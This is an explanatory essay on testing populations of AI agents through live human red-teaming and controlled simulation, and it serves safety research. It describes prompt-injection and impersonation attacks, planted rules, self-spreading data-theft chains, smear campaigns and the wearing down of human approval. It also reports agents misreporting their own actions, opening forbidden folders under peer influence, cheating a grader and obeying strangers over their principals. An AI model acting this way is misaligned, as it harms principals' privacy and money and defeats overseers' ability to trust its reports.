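# Human red-teaming and synthetic simulation as ways to test populations of AI agents

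## What are the two kinds of test, and what is each meant to show?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory or messaging so that it can act over many steps instead of only answering a question. It may read email, book a meeting, pay a bill or post on a forum. The person it acts for is its principal. An agent population is a group of agents that share a channel, market, forum or workspace and can affect one another there. Such populations already exist. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each with a human principal, posted on forums, sent one another messages and traded goods.

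Researchers can test in two ways whether someone could turn a population of AI agents against the people it serves. In human red-teaming, people attack the population live. In synthetic simulation, researchers build their own population, have a script or another language model play the attacker, and run the simulation repeatedly under conditions they set. In practice the two methods overlap a good deal, and some of the terms researchers use for them have more than one meaning.

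Suppose 25 households on one street each have an agent that buys, sells and lends things for them on a shared forum, where upvotes push a post towards the top. Someone wants the other 24 agents to believe, falsely, that Ruth's agent takes payment and never delivers. "Believe" is shorthand for behaviour visible in the logs: an agent repeats the claim, upvotes it, or turns down a fair offer from Ruth's agent because of it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues give the same caution about their own use of such words in *Agents of Chaos*, a live test of agents in February 2026.

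Manipulation is when an attacker deceives or pressures agents into believing, disclosing or doing something against their principals' interests, such as giving out a household's bank balance. An attacker is unlikely to stop at one message, and all the attempts one attacker makes at one goal form a campaign.

The attack success rate depends heavily on what one counts. Say he sends 40 messages, two of them each persuade one agent, those two agents pass the story on, and by the end of the week 15 of the 24 agents shun Ruth's. The success rate is 5% of messages, about 63% of agents, or 100% of campaigns, since there was only one. Published results show a similar gap. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) built a synthetic society of 100 agents and had a language model write scenarios meant to provoke unsafe behaviour. In one configuration, it reports unsafe behaviour in 5.8%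 of the cases in which an agent was tested, but at least one unsafe agent in 13% of the scenarios.

A governance rule is any mechanism meant to keep a population in order, such as a reputation score, a rate limit, a vote, an identity check, or human approval before money moves. On Microsoft Research's platform, agents with low reputation scores lost access to certain tools, and every agent had to wait 30 minutes between posts. Upvotes on the street forum bury spam, but they also push a lie to the top of the page if enough agents vote for it, so a rule can be both a defence and a target. Whether an attacker can get through is therefore a separate question from whether a given rule makes that less likely. The second question calls for comparing the population with the rule to the same population without it.

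### From war games to agents with email accounts

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces red-teaming to military war-gaming, where a red team had to think like the enemy and expose the weak points of a plan. The practice then spread to cybersecurity, where red teams simulate break-ins. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines AI red-teaming as adversarially probing generative systems to surface harms, a definition that doesn't require a human attacker. Of the 228 exercises and methods the paper reviewed, 38 were manual and 190 automated, though it points out that people still write the instructions the attacking model follows. The terms "human red team" and "simulated attacker" therefore specify who is attacking in a way that "red-teaming" alone does not.

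Two studies from 2022 applied the two methods to chat models, though crowdworkers had already attacked chatbots for earlier research. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to get an AI assistant to say harmful things, using whatever lines of attack they chose. The workers made 38,961 attempts and scored each for success from 0 to 4. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a model instead of crowdworkers to write half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's answers as offensive. A study from the following year had a whole population of agents but no attackers. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) simulated a town of 25 agents, gave one the idea of running for mayor and another the idea of throwing a party,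 and then did not intervene. After two days of game time, 8 agents knew about the candidacy and 13 about the party. Simulations have since grown to societies of a million agents, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues combined human attackers with a group of agents. They gave the agents email accounts, lasting memory and shell access (the power to run commands on a computer), placed them in shared chat channels, and invited twenty AI researchers to break them over two weeks.

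Testing many agents involves watching more than testing one model does. An attack on a chatbot is over once the chatbot has answered. On the street forum, the damage may come days later, from agents the attacker never contacted, so testers have to watch the whole forum over time. They also can't rerun a live forum's history.

### Who attacks, and what they attack

The attacker and the population can vary independently, which gives four kinds of test. In a live population, agents act for real principals and keep the history they have built up. A live population can be closed to the public, as were Microsoft Research's sandboxed internal platform and the agents that Shapira and colleagues kept on isolated machines. In a synthetic population, the researchers create every agent and can delete them all and start again.

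| | Live population, with principals | Synthetic population |
|---|---|---|
| A person attacks | Finding failures that nobody had listed, in conditions close to real use. One success proves that a failure can happen but gives no rate. | Seeing what human inventiveness adds while the agents and rules stay fixed. Recording attacks for later replay. Trying things too harmful to try on real principals. |
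| A script or model attacks | Repeating a known attack on a system in use, for instance after a change of rules. Nobody can reset the agents' history between attempts. | Measuring how often an attack works and what makes it work more or less often, over many runs, with a rule and without it. |

*Agents of Chaos* belongs in the top left cell and *Kaleidoscopic Teaming* in the bottom right, but many tests don't fit neatly into one cell. In one Microsoft Research test, the attacker worked through three agents registered under official-sounding names, so there were machines between the person and the victims. In the town that Park and colleagues built, users could step in and talk to the agents, which would put it in the top right cell if it had included an attack.

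Recording an attack and replaying it also moves a test from one cell to another. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a simulated control room, a language model first conducted attacks over many turns. The researchers then froze those sessions and replayed them unchanged to each agent under test. Since every defender faces the same sequence, any difference in the results comes from the defender or its defences. Researchers can also replay attacks made by people, but a recording cannot adapt. If a neighbour's agent asks for proof that Ruth's agent cheated, a human attacker will invent some, whereas a recording just continues to its next message. *NRT-Bench* therefore warns against treating its fixed attacks as the worst that an adaptive attacker could do.

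### Two meanings of "baseline"

The word can mean a no-attack control, in which the same population runs without an adversary to show what it does anyway. This matters more for populations than for chatbots because agents spread stories unprompted. In the simulated town, 13 agents knew about the party without any attack. On the street forum, one late delivery and some careless gossip might turn 12 agents against Ruth's without anyone lying. If 15 shun it after the attack, subtracting those 12 leaves 3 attributable to the attacker.

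*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) builds this comparison with some care. Twelve agents interact for 15 quiet rounds. The researchers then copy the exact state of the population and run the copies for another 60 rounds, one with attackers and one without. The effect of the attack is

attack effect = mean outcome with the attack − mean outcome in the matched run without it

Some of these populations crossed the paper's threshold for "capture" with no attacker present. This happened in 5 of 6 unattacked runs when the agents saw one another's genuine explanations, and in none of 6 when random words replaced the explanations. With genuine explanations, the outcome that attackers would push for stood at 62.0% without an attack, and the attack added only 2.8 points. With random words, it stood at 37.1%, and the attack added 14.0 points. Six runs per condition is a small sample, but anyone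 who had looked only at the attacked runs would have blamed the attackers for a result that the agents mostly reached by themselves.

"Baseline" can also mean a run with simulated attackers and no live human, under conditions that the researcher fixes and can repeat. A human red team's results can then be compared with this synthetic baseline. Suppose 4 agents shun Ruth's when nobody attacks, 14 when a script posts the same complaint every morning, and 15 when a skilled person spends a week on it. The forum is easy to manipulate, and the skilled person added very little. If the script's figure were 5 instead of 14, exploiting the weakness would take a person, or at least something cleverer than that script. Only the scripted run distinguishes these two cases, since the other two figures are the same in both.

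"Baseline" is used in other ways too. Ganguli and colleagues call a chat model with no safety measures a "baseline or control model", and *Kaleidoscopic Teaming* uses the word for the simplest version of the attacker. Both uses are reasonable, but neither baseline shows what a population does when left alone.

### Agents under test and agents as stand-ins

The term "simulated agent" is also ambiguous. It can mean software that carries out tasks for a user or a language model that imitates human subjects in experiments from economics, psychology and social science. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes both traditions.

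In the first use of simulation, researchers test the agents themselves. If deployed agents run on a certain model and researchers put 25 copies of that model on a test forum, the copies are the same kind of system as the deployed agents. A critic could object that the forum is too tidy or the agents' memories too short, but the researchers don't have to assume anything about human psychology.

In the second use, each agent stands in for a person, and researchers interpret the results at the level of the group. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) is about this use. Any conclusion depends on the premise that people would have done the same as the agents. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) calls this premise the "substitution thesis" and argues that there is a large gap between its promise and its practical usefulness.

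A single simulation can contain both. Put the 25 agents on a test forum, add a model that plays Ruth's neighbour approving payments, and add another that plays the liar. The 25 are under test while the neighbour and the liar are stand-ins, and a finding that depends on how quickly the neighbour notices something odd is weaker than one that depends only on the agents. It's easy to forget that the simulated attacker is a stand-in. (Unless the attacker one fears is itself a model, in which case the objection mostly goes away.)

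Some studies combine both kinds of test in one agent. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* tests agents for safety, but it also has an orchestrating model impose emotions and beliefs on them so that they interact like a human society. It isn't obvious whether results from an agent with an assigned mood apply to the agents people deploy, to people, or to neither. The town of 2023 is a clearer case, since Park and colleagues built its inhabitants as believable proxies for human behaviour. Even so, they warned that a carefully built conversation might convince an agent of a past event that never happened. That is a weakness of the agent as software, and the one Ruth's enemy needs to exploit.

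### Finding failures and measuring them

The usual argument for human red-teaming is that people find failures nobody specified in advance. Shapira and colleagues say they were looking for "unknown unknowns" rather than estimating failure rates, because one concrete counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable. The usual argument for simulation is that researchers can change one thing, hold the rest constant and count the outcomes. Both claims are plausible and can be tested.

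Early work on chatbots gives some support to each kind of test. Perez and colleagues found that a chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of the questions their model wrote, a rate that volunteers could not have measured with so little effort. But they say that a clean result would show low risk only on the kind of cases tested. When they trained the attacking model to succeed more often, one version drew offensive replies over 40% of the time, but it relied heavily on one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Of the questions written by paid human adversaries, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the model's. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two methods focus on different failures and complement each other. Their evidence comes from single chatbots in 2022 and may not carry over to populations of agents.

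In a more recent comparison, Microsoft reports that in its simulated marketplace Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection (instructions planted in text that an agent reads), while on the live network even models like GPT-5 struggled. The comparison is weak evidence that live tests expose what simulations miss, because the model, the setting and the attacks all changed between the two, and any of them could explain the difference.

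Either half of this contrast could be false. A human team might spend two weeks finding only attacks that a script would have tried within hours, and a simulation might give a precise success rate for a forum unlike any in use. To find out which half holds on Ruth's street, one would have to give people and simulated attackers the same goal and the same amount of time against copies of the same 25 agents, then replay any attacks that only the people found.

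## What have people found by attacking live agent populations?

In two studies from the first half of 2026, people attacked agents that were already running, with working inboxes, memories of past conversations and, in most cases, real principals. Shapira and colleagues had six agents and twenty attackers, and Microsoft Research had more than 100 agents. The attackers got agents to wipe a mail system, disclose bank details, join in a false accusation and pass a harmful message to one another. Neither study gives failure rates. Shapira and colleagues argue that they didn't need them, but whether they are right depends on the result in question.

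### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues built their agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory files, software tools, a scheduler and messaging. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared a server on Discord, a chat service. Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a separate server. All six could rewrite their own instruction files.

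The two models can't be compared fairly because every Kimi agent was on one server and every Claude agent was on the other, with different people in charge and different attacks. If Ash fell for more attacks than Doug, the model may or may not be the reason.

The agents were also less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests. A timer woke each agent every 30 minutes, but people initiated most of the agents' actions, and before a software update on 10 February, scheduled jobs often failed to run. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered.

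The team first had the agents send greetings to members of the lab. Then it invited everyone in the lab, and some collaborators, to try to break the agents. The attackers chose their own targets and methods, and the team did not record every failed attempt.

Counting the cases takes some care. Shapira and colleagues announce eleven case studies in their abstract and ten in the body of the same paper, and they number sixteen. The last five are attacks that failed. On the project's home page, Bau Lab (2026) lists all sixteen as incidents but describes six of them, Case 9 and Cases 12 to 16, as occasions when the agents "got it right". That leaves ten in which something went wrong, which may be where the ten comes from. (One of those ten, Case 11, took place after the two weeks were over.)

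The February preprint and the later web version also disagree on facts. In the preprint, two agents set up by a researcher to reply to each other kept going for at least nine days, but in the web version they stopped on their own after about an hour. The preprint states that Ash "readily complied" with an attacker's planted rules, while the web version reports that Ash refused about half the time. Both corrections make the agents look less helpless. The web version links its claims to the raw logs, so it is the better guide where the two differ.

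### A secret that cost an agent its email

In Case 1, Natalie Shapira, who was not Ash's principal, emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep this secret. Ash agreed, but then stated on a public Discord channel that it would reply by email only, which revealed that there was a secret. She asked it to delete the email. Nobody had given Ash a tool for deleting email, and she turned down the partial fixes it offered. Ash also suggested wiping its whole mail setup, which it presented as the extreme option. She agreed, and agreed again when it asked a second time.

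Ash reset its mail client and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, where Ash's principal, Chris, saw it. Ash had lost its access to email, and Chris had to reinstall the client by hand. According to Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly*, Shapira told Wired that she hadn't expected things to break so fast.

Ash's false report matters as much as the damage. If Chris had believed it, the case would have been recorded as one in which the agent kept the secret but did some damage. In several cases, Shapira and colleagues found the same gap between what agents reported and what they had done, so testers have to check the state of the machine and can't rely on the agent's account.

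Chris asked Ash to write up the previous day's exchange, and Ash posted its account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent there, which nobody in the lab controlled, put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

Case 7 also tested whether persistence works. Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of the six justifiably complained, then rejected every remedy as inadequate. Ash removed the names from its memory files, showed him what it had removed, and agreed to leave the server, but refused to erase its entire memory file. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but responded again whenever someone new wrote to it. After more than an hour, Chris told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay.

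### Strangers and impostors

Ash gave way in those cases after a good deal of pushing, but in Case 2 agents did what strangers asked with hardly any. Doug and Mira ran commands, moved files and listed directories for people who had no connection to their principal, Andy, and they mostly refused only when a request looked openly suspicious. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with Andy but gave away Andy's private email address. After a researcher blamed Ash for a technical mix-up and then claimed to be short of time, Ash sent him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent nine full messages.

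In Case 3, the team gave the agent Jarvis a fictional principal and planted that person's Social Security number, bank account and medical details in ordinary emails. Jarvis refused a direct request for the number, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it unredacted. The refusal seems to have depended on how the request looked rather than on what the answer would contain. A tester who stopped after the first refusal would have recorded a pass.

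In Case 8, an attacker pretended to be Chris. Discord users can change their display names but not their user IDs. Ash already distrusted the attacker, and when they took Chris's name in the same channel, it checked the ID and refused. The attacker then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation in that channel and accepted the name as proof of identity. It deleted its memory and instruction files, took on a new name and let the attacker reassign administrative access.

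Ash's identity check therefore worked in the original conversation but failed to protect it in a new one. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the principal's fixed ID into the agent's instructions, which they say helps on Discord but gets much harder once an agent works across several platforms. They also report that several researchers tried and failed to pose as the principal before one found the gap. Any of those failed attempts alone would have suggested that Ash was safe from impostors.

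### From one agent to the next

Most of the sixteen cases could have happened to an agent working alone. Only about six depend on agents interacting with one another, and these are the most relevant to populations.

Case 10 is the fullest example. A researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for the Discord server with him and to keep a link to it in memory. The document was stored on an outside website where the researcher could still edit it, and he later added rules that suited him. Following those rules, Ash emailed Flux to try to get it to shut down and removed people from the server, including Shapira. Ash also sent Jarvis the link, though nothing in the researcher's requests or the document called for that. This gave the attacker a possible way to influence an agent he had not approached. Shapira and colleagues do not show that Jarvis followed the rules or that Flux shut down.

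The corrected figure for Case 10 shows how much the unit of counting matters. Ash refused roughly half the time. After a refusal, the researcher reworded the rule, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. The attack therefore succeeded on about half of the requests but achieved every goal. A recorded attack can't adapt to refusals, so it would have succeeded only about half the time.

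Case 11 tested whether an agent would spread slander. Shapira posed as Chris, told Ash that a certain man was planning violence, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and others, and within minutes members of the lab were writing to ask what was going on. According to the heading on the session's log, Ash contacted more than 52 agents. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. The case doesn't show what the agents that received the accusation did next.

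Agents also passed on useful skills by the same route. In Case 9, Doug taught Mira to download research papers. Doug's first instructions failed on Mira's machine, which had a different setup, and the two worked on the problem until one suggestion succeeded. Shapira and colleagues point out that a channel that carries a skill from one agent to another can also carry an unsafe habit, though their evidence is a single instance, Case 10.

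The team's attempts to trap agents in endless conversation (Case 4) grew out of a mistake. Two agents seemed to be stuck answering each other, and their principal panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the exchange going. So even people who ran the system and knew everyone on it could mistake a person's actions for the agents' own.

### Attacks that failed

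Failed attacks matter too, because a list of only the successful ones would make any system look hopeless. In Case 12, an agent refused to broadcast a malicious announcement to other agents, whether the attacker hid the instructions in code, put them in an image or disguised them as system settings, which the attacker tried in more than 14 variations. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, even after Shapira explained that it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis disclosed the contents of a mailbox but refused to alter the records in it. In the few cases tried, these agents were much more willing to disclose information than to tamper with it.

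In Case 15, a researcher wrote to the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be the real Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking Andy's Discord account, one of the accounts supposedly stolen. An impostor would have given the same reassuring answer. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further confirmation, although both were relying on the same account.

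In Case 16, Shapira separately asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira, unprompted, that the request fitted a pattern of manipulation, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may well have gone back to complying the next time.

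Bau Lab objects to calling these cases "failed experiments" because the agents did what one would want. That objection is fair for Cases 12 to 14 but generous for Case 15, where the right answer came from a check that could not have detected the problem.

Some agents may also have been cautious because they suspected a test. Doug said so in Case 15, and Futurism reports that some agents were alarmed to find themselves part of one. An agent that is careful only when it suspects researchers are testing it will resist attacks better in a lab than it resists real attackers.

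### More than 100 agents on one platform

Microsoft Research tested agents that relied less on people to prompt them, since a timer woke each one every few minutes. The agents ran on versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and each had access to its principal's wallet. They had built up weeks of conversations, relationships and reputations before the attacks began. The attacks were designed to work through several agents at once.

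In one attack, a single agent received a message, presented as a kind of game, with instructions to send back private data from its principal's wallet, pick another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions. All six agents in the test group sent the data and forwarded the message. After six steps the message returned to the first agent and went round again, for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit limits on how many actions they could take. By then the attack had used over 100 model calls, billed to the victims' principals.

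Six out of six sounds like a very high rate, and it may be. If each agent obeys with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the message gets through all six is

P(all six obey) = *p*⁶

That probability is under 2% when *p* = 0.5 and reaches 50% only when *p* is about 0.89. So if the team tried one chain and it worked, that would be decent evidence that these agents nearly always obeyed. The evidence would be much weaker if the team had tried thirty chains and described the best one. Microsoft Research does not say how many chains it tried.

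The smear campaign comes close to what Ruth's enemy wanted on the street forum. The attacker got one agent to post a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to upvote it and comment. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of them, or 36%, and the other 41 averaged fewer than five each. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the target had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and got more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted, and the first agent's principal had neither written nor approved the accusation.

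Fewer than 42 agents joined in of their own accord, because the 42 include some that the attacker nudged and at least one that objected. The figures also count comments, not refusals to trade. Nothing in the account shows whether any agent treated the target differently afterwards, which is what would matter to Ruth.

A third attack exploited the way agents verify claims. The attacker's three official-sounding agents each wrote to the victim about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. The messages were supposed to look unrelated, although in one case all three arrived within eight seconds. That victim replied with the names of five agents it had been corresponding with, a summary of each conversation, and timestamps. Another agent ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Microsoft Research says that "many" agents complied and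 some resisted, including one that remarked that "a chorus is not a credential". Doug and Mira had made a similar mistake by asking for confirmation from a source that could not settle the matter.

In the fourth attack, the attacker never contacted the victim directly. It told a go-between agent to help the victim settle in and to report back on how the victim was set up. The go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and over five messages the victim disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. Nothing the victim could see pointed to the attacker, so finding the source would have meant tracing messages across the whole platform.

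Microsoft Research claims that none of these attacks can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation. This is true of the loop, the growing thread and the rewritten questionnaire, but less true of the underlying weakness. A tester could send a single agent a fake message from a "colleague" and see whether it gives up the wallet data. An agent that always refused would break the chain. Single-agent tests would miss how far the damage spreads, but they could catch some of the weaknesses that let it start.

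The attacks also changed the forum. One agent, whose instructions contained only a general line about protecting its principal's data, began posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the top posts. Other agents later echoed its language when refusing attacks that had worked before, and some new agents adopted the more cautious habits before anyone had attacked them.

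### What one counterexample proves

Shapira and colleagues did not use rates because a single counterexample proves a vulnerability, whereas proving robustness takes extensive evidence. This reasoning is sound because "This agent never gives its mailbox to a stranger" is a claim about every possible request, so one successful request refutes it.

But the refutation applies only to the system that failed, and that system was unusual. OpenClaw's security advice is that its agents are not meant for several users at once, and that untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. Shapira and colleagues followed neither piece of advice, and they gave the agents more control over their machines than the default settings allow. In the web version, they acknowledge departing from the security advice and call the system "homebrewed", but they don't do so in the preprint's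 description of the setup. Case 2 therefore shows what can happen when someone ignores the instructions, but it is weak evidence about an agent that talks only to its principal.

One reply to this objection is that people do ignore instructions. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, more than 1,800 exposed OpenClaw installations were leaking passwords and access keys within a week of its release in January 2026, so a careless setup is realistic to test. The objection is also much weaker against Microsoft Research's work, because its platform was built for agents to talk to one another and kept its reputation scores and rate limits on throughout.

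Deciding what the attacker caused is harder. When Jarvis sends a stranger a Social Security number at the stranger's request, the log shows the cause and no control run is needed. The log is also enough for the message that passed through six agents, since one can follow it from each agent to the next. The smear thread needs a comparison, but Microsoft Research does not report how many comments an ordinary post drew, or how the forum responded to an accusation that nobody pushed. The attacker planted the lie, but if agents on this forum write 250 comments under any warning about another agent, the nudging added little and the forum itself is the problem. A run with no attack would separate the effect of the nudging from the forum's usual behavior, and so would a run with the lie but without the nudges.

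The evidence that cautious habits spread has the same weakness, but worse, because it depends on comparing earlier attacks with later ones. The manifesto may have made agents warier, but they may also have recognised an attack they had already seen, or the later attempts may have reached agents that would have refused all along. The echoed language is evidence of the manifesto's influence because it shows where the agents got their words, but it doesn't necessarily show why they refused. Microsoft Research speaks only of early signs. If the attacks did change the population, each one met a slightly different population from the one before, which makes their success difficult to compare.

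Showing that an attack can work is also little help to someone who can fix only a few vulnerabilities and has to choose among them, because an attack that works on one agent in fifty counts the same as one that works on nearly all of them. Microsoft Research ends its write-up by calling for controlled benchmarks to measure the risks and the effect of countermeasures, which amounts to asking for synthetic simulation.

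### A year of red-teaming, without numbers

In April 2025, Microsoft published its first list of the ways agents fail, based largely on interviews and on threats its staff could foresee. In June 2026, its AI Red Team added seven categories based on twelve months of attacks on deployed systems. One of them, "inter-agent trust escalation", covers cases where an agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions, and the agent that assigns work doesn't check the claim. The others include poisoned plugins, instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen, and early messages that bias an agent's later decisions without setting off an alarm at any one step.

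Microsoft's testers succeeded most consistently at getting round human approval, which they did "at very high frequency". They wore people down with requests, or split an action into steps that each looked too small to need a review. Instructions planted in outside content and in an agent's memory also worked at "high frequency". This fits the other two studies fairly well. Ash gave up its mail client and its place on the server one concession at a time, and the constitution was an outside document linked from an agent's memory.

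But Microsoft's announcement does not give the number of systems, attempts or successes behind "very high", and testers who keep going until an attack works will naturally report frequent success. It gives no frequency, even in words, for trust between agents, the category closest to the subject of populations. The team and Microsoft Research both hold that such failures will not show up in tests of the model alone, and that finding them requires attacks on the whole system over many steps.

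All the models in the two live studies are now out of date. By October 2026, Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, and OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra. Nobody seems to have published a replication of Shapira and colleagues' work with newer models, so it's unclear how many of the findings still hold.

Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could probably fix from those that come from how language models work. Ash mishandled the secret because it had no tool for deleting email, which a developer could add. The planted constitution worked because a model receives its principal's instructions and a stranger's document as the same stream of text, with no reliable way to tell which has authority. If they are right, a newer agent with a tool for deleting email would keep its mail client but could still follow the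 planted rules. Rerunning the same sixteen cases on the same setup with a newer model would be a simple way to test this.

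## What have controlled synthetic populations shown?

Researchers who build their own population of agents can reset it and run it again without the attack, as often as their budget allows. Nobody can do this with Microsoft Research's forum to see how its agents would have behaved without the lie in the smear thread. In the experiments below, the population ranges from one live agent among ten scripted teammates to ten live agents that spent more than two weeks together. The more freedom the agents had, the harder it was to tell what the attack had caused.

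### Building a controlled run

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether it matters how many agents accuse Ruth's agent of cheating. She would work roughly as follows:

1. Fix the population. She chooses the model behind each of the 25 agents, writes its role and instructions, decides what it remembers at the start and how long it keeps new memories, and settles who can read whose posts.
2. Choose the attacker. A script posts the same words every time, so any difference between runs comes from the agents. A language model can answer objections, but it attacks a little differently in each run, which adds noise.
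3. Change one thing, such as the number of accusers, and leave everything else alone.
4. Repeat, because language models choose their words partly at random and identical starts can lead to different endings.
5. Run the same population with no attacker and compare the results.

She also has to decide beforehand what counts as harm (a refused offer, say, but not a rude comment) and whether to count agents or whole runs.

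A run with no attack is worth including because agents can misbehave without an attacker, even though it costs about as much as an attacked run and may seem unlikely to turn up anything. In a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures with a message board, a shared knowledge base and a rule against fooling the grader, as The Indian Express reports in *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* Within an hour, some agents had found a way to cheat, and the trick spread through the knowledge base and private messages. Other agents audited the fraudulent proofs, staged boycotts and lodged complaints. The study had no attacker, but if it had included a planted agent that promoted cheating, that agent could easily have been blamed.

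### Ten scripted teammates

The security company Check Point wanted to measure how strongly an agent's teammates affect its willingness to break a rule. It had in mind a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In one message, an agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Check Point's experiment, which its engineer Viljami Laurmaa describes in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, used only one live agent.

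The agent worked in a finance team and had to finish a report. The report needed a file from a folder the agent had been instructed not to open, so it could obey only by reporting the obstacle and asking someone to step in. Before every step, the agent checked a board where ten teammates posted updates. Check Point had written all the updates in advance, so it could run each condition hundreds of times and change only the updates between conditions. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent opened the folder.

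| What the teammates did | Violation rate | Baseline for that series |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction was gone and that several of them had read the file | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that three blocked tickets cost more than a brief look | 9% | 33% |
| Asked for a favour in return for earlier help | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate accepted the rule, then reported opening the folder | 48% | 33% |
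| Four teammates did so | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates did so | 98% | 44% |

An agent broke the rule less often when its teammates urged it to than when they left it alone, and it sometimes replied that the rule was "categorical". But when eight teammates changed their minds, without giving reasons or asking the agent to do anything, it almost always opened the folder. A tester who had tried only persuasion would have concluded that teammates were harmless or even a good influence.

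The agent's own account did not reveal the cause. In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, it never mentioned a teammate. About 90% of the time it gave no explanation, and otherwise it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. Only the comparison between runs shows the teammates' influence, whereas the log was enough to show why Jarvis gave a stranger a Social Security number.

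Why reversals work is less clear. Laurmaa compares the result to Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people went along with a group that was plainly wrong. He also suggests that a teammate who changes its mind may seem to have learned something new. This second explanation seems at least as good, because the agent had already read that the restriction was gone, and a careful human employee who saw eight colleagues change course might also conclude that the rule had changed. To test it, the folder's owner could confirm that the rule still stands before the eight reversals are run again. If the agent still opened the folder, the explanation would have to be closer to conformity.

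Laurmaa also reports no condition in which eight teammates say from the start that they have opened the folder, without urging the agent to follow. This makes it hard to separate the effect of changing one's mind from the effect of being in the majority.

Check Point tuned the scenario towards a violation rate of about 50%, which left room for the arguments to lower the rate and the reversals to raise it. Because of this tuning, the 44% rate is not an estimate of how often finance agents open forbidden folders, and the rise of 54 points may not apply elsewhere either. Going from 44% to 98% multiplies the odds of a violation by about 62. The same factor would take an agent from 1% to about 39%, but the experiment doesn't show that the factor stays the same at other starting rates.

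The scripted teammates also couldn't respond to the agent. In a real team, the agent saying it would obey the rule might have stopped a colleague from opening the folder. Check Point found that messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones. This addresses the concern that the script was unnaturally persuasive, but doesn't show how the results would change if teammates could respond.

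Check Point sells software that blocks this kind of access, and Laurmaa's article ends by recommending it. The article doesn't name the model or give the exact number of runs, so an outsider would struggle to repeat the experiment.

### A forum that asks for a secret

AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, ran a larger test in which nine coding agents had to repair a broken pricing service while keeping an access token secret, according to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*. The solution was on a forum with 24 other agents, but to get it, an agent had to post the token and run an installation script from a source it had no reason to trust.

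Over 181 trials with this swarm, the agents posted the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%. On an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. This comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that these agents are careless with secrets in every setting.

It is less clear which feature of the swarm made the difference. The swarm forum had many agents, and they withheld a solution and demanded something in exchange for it. If agents on the ordinary forum helped freely, the results show that agents will meet a demand to get a solution they need, and the number of peers may have mattered little. Repeating the same demand with one other agent, then four, then 24 would help to settle this, much as Check Point did with its reversals.

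AE Studio isolated the effect of a threat more cleanly. It told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of those agents, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of agents that received no threat. The threat came from the task instructions, not the forum, so a principal who tries to motivate an agent this way may make an attacker's job easier.

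In the main trials, the agents' instructions mentioned the forum. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes a further 49 runs in which they didn't. Agents opened the forum in 80% of these runs and signed up in 59%, but only three posted the token and five ran the script.

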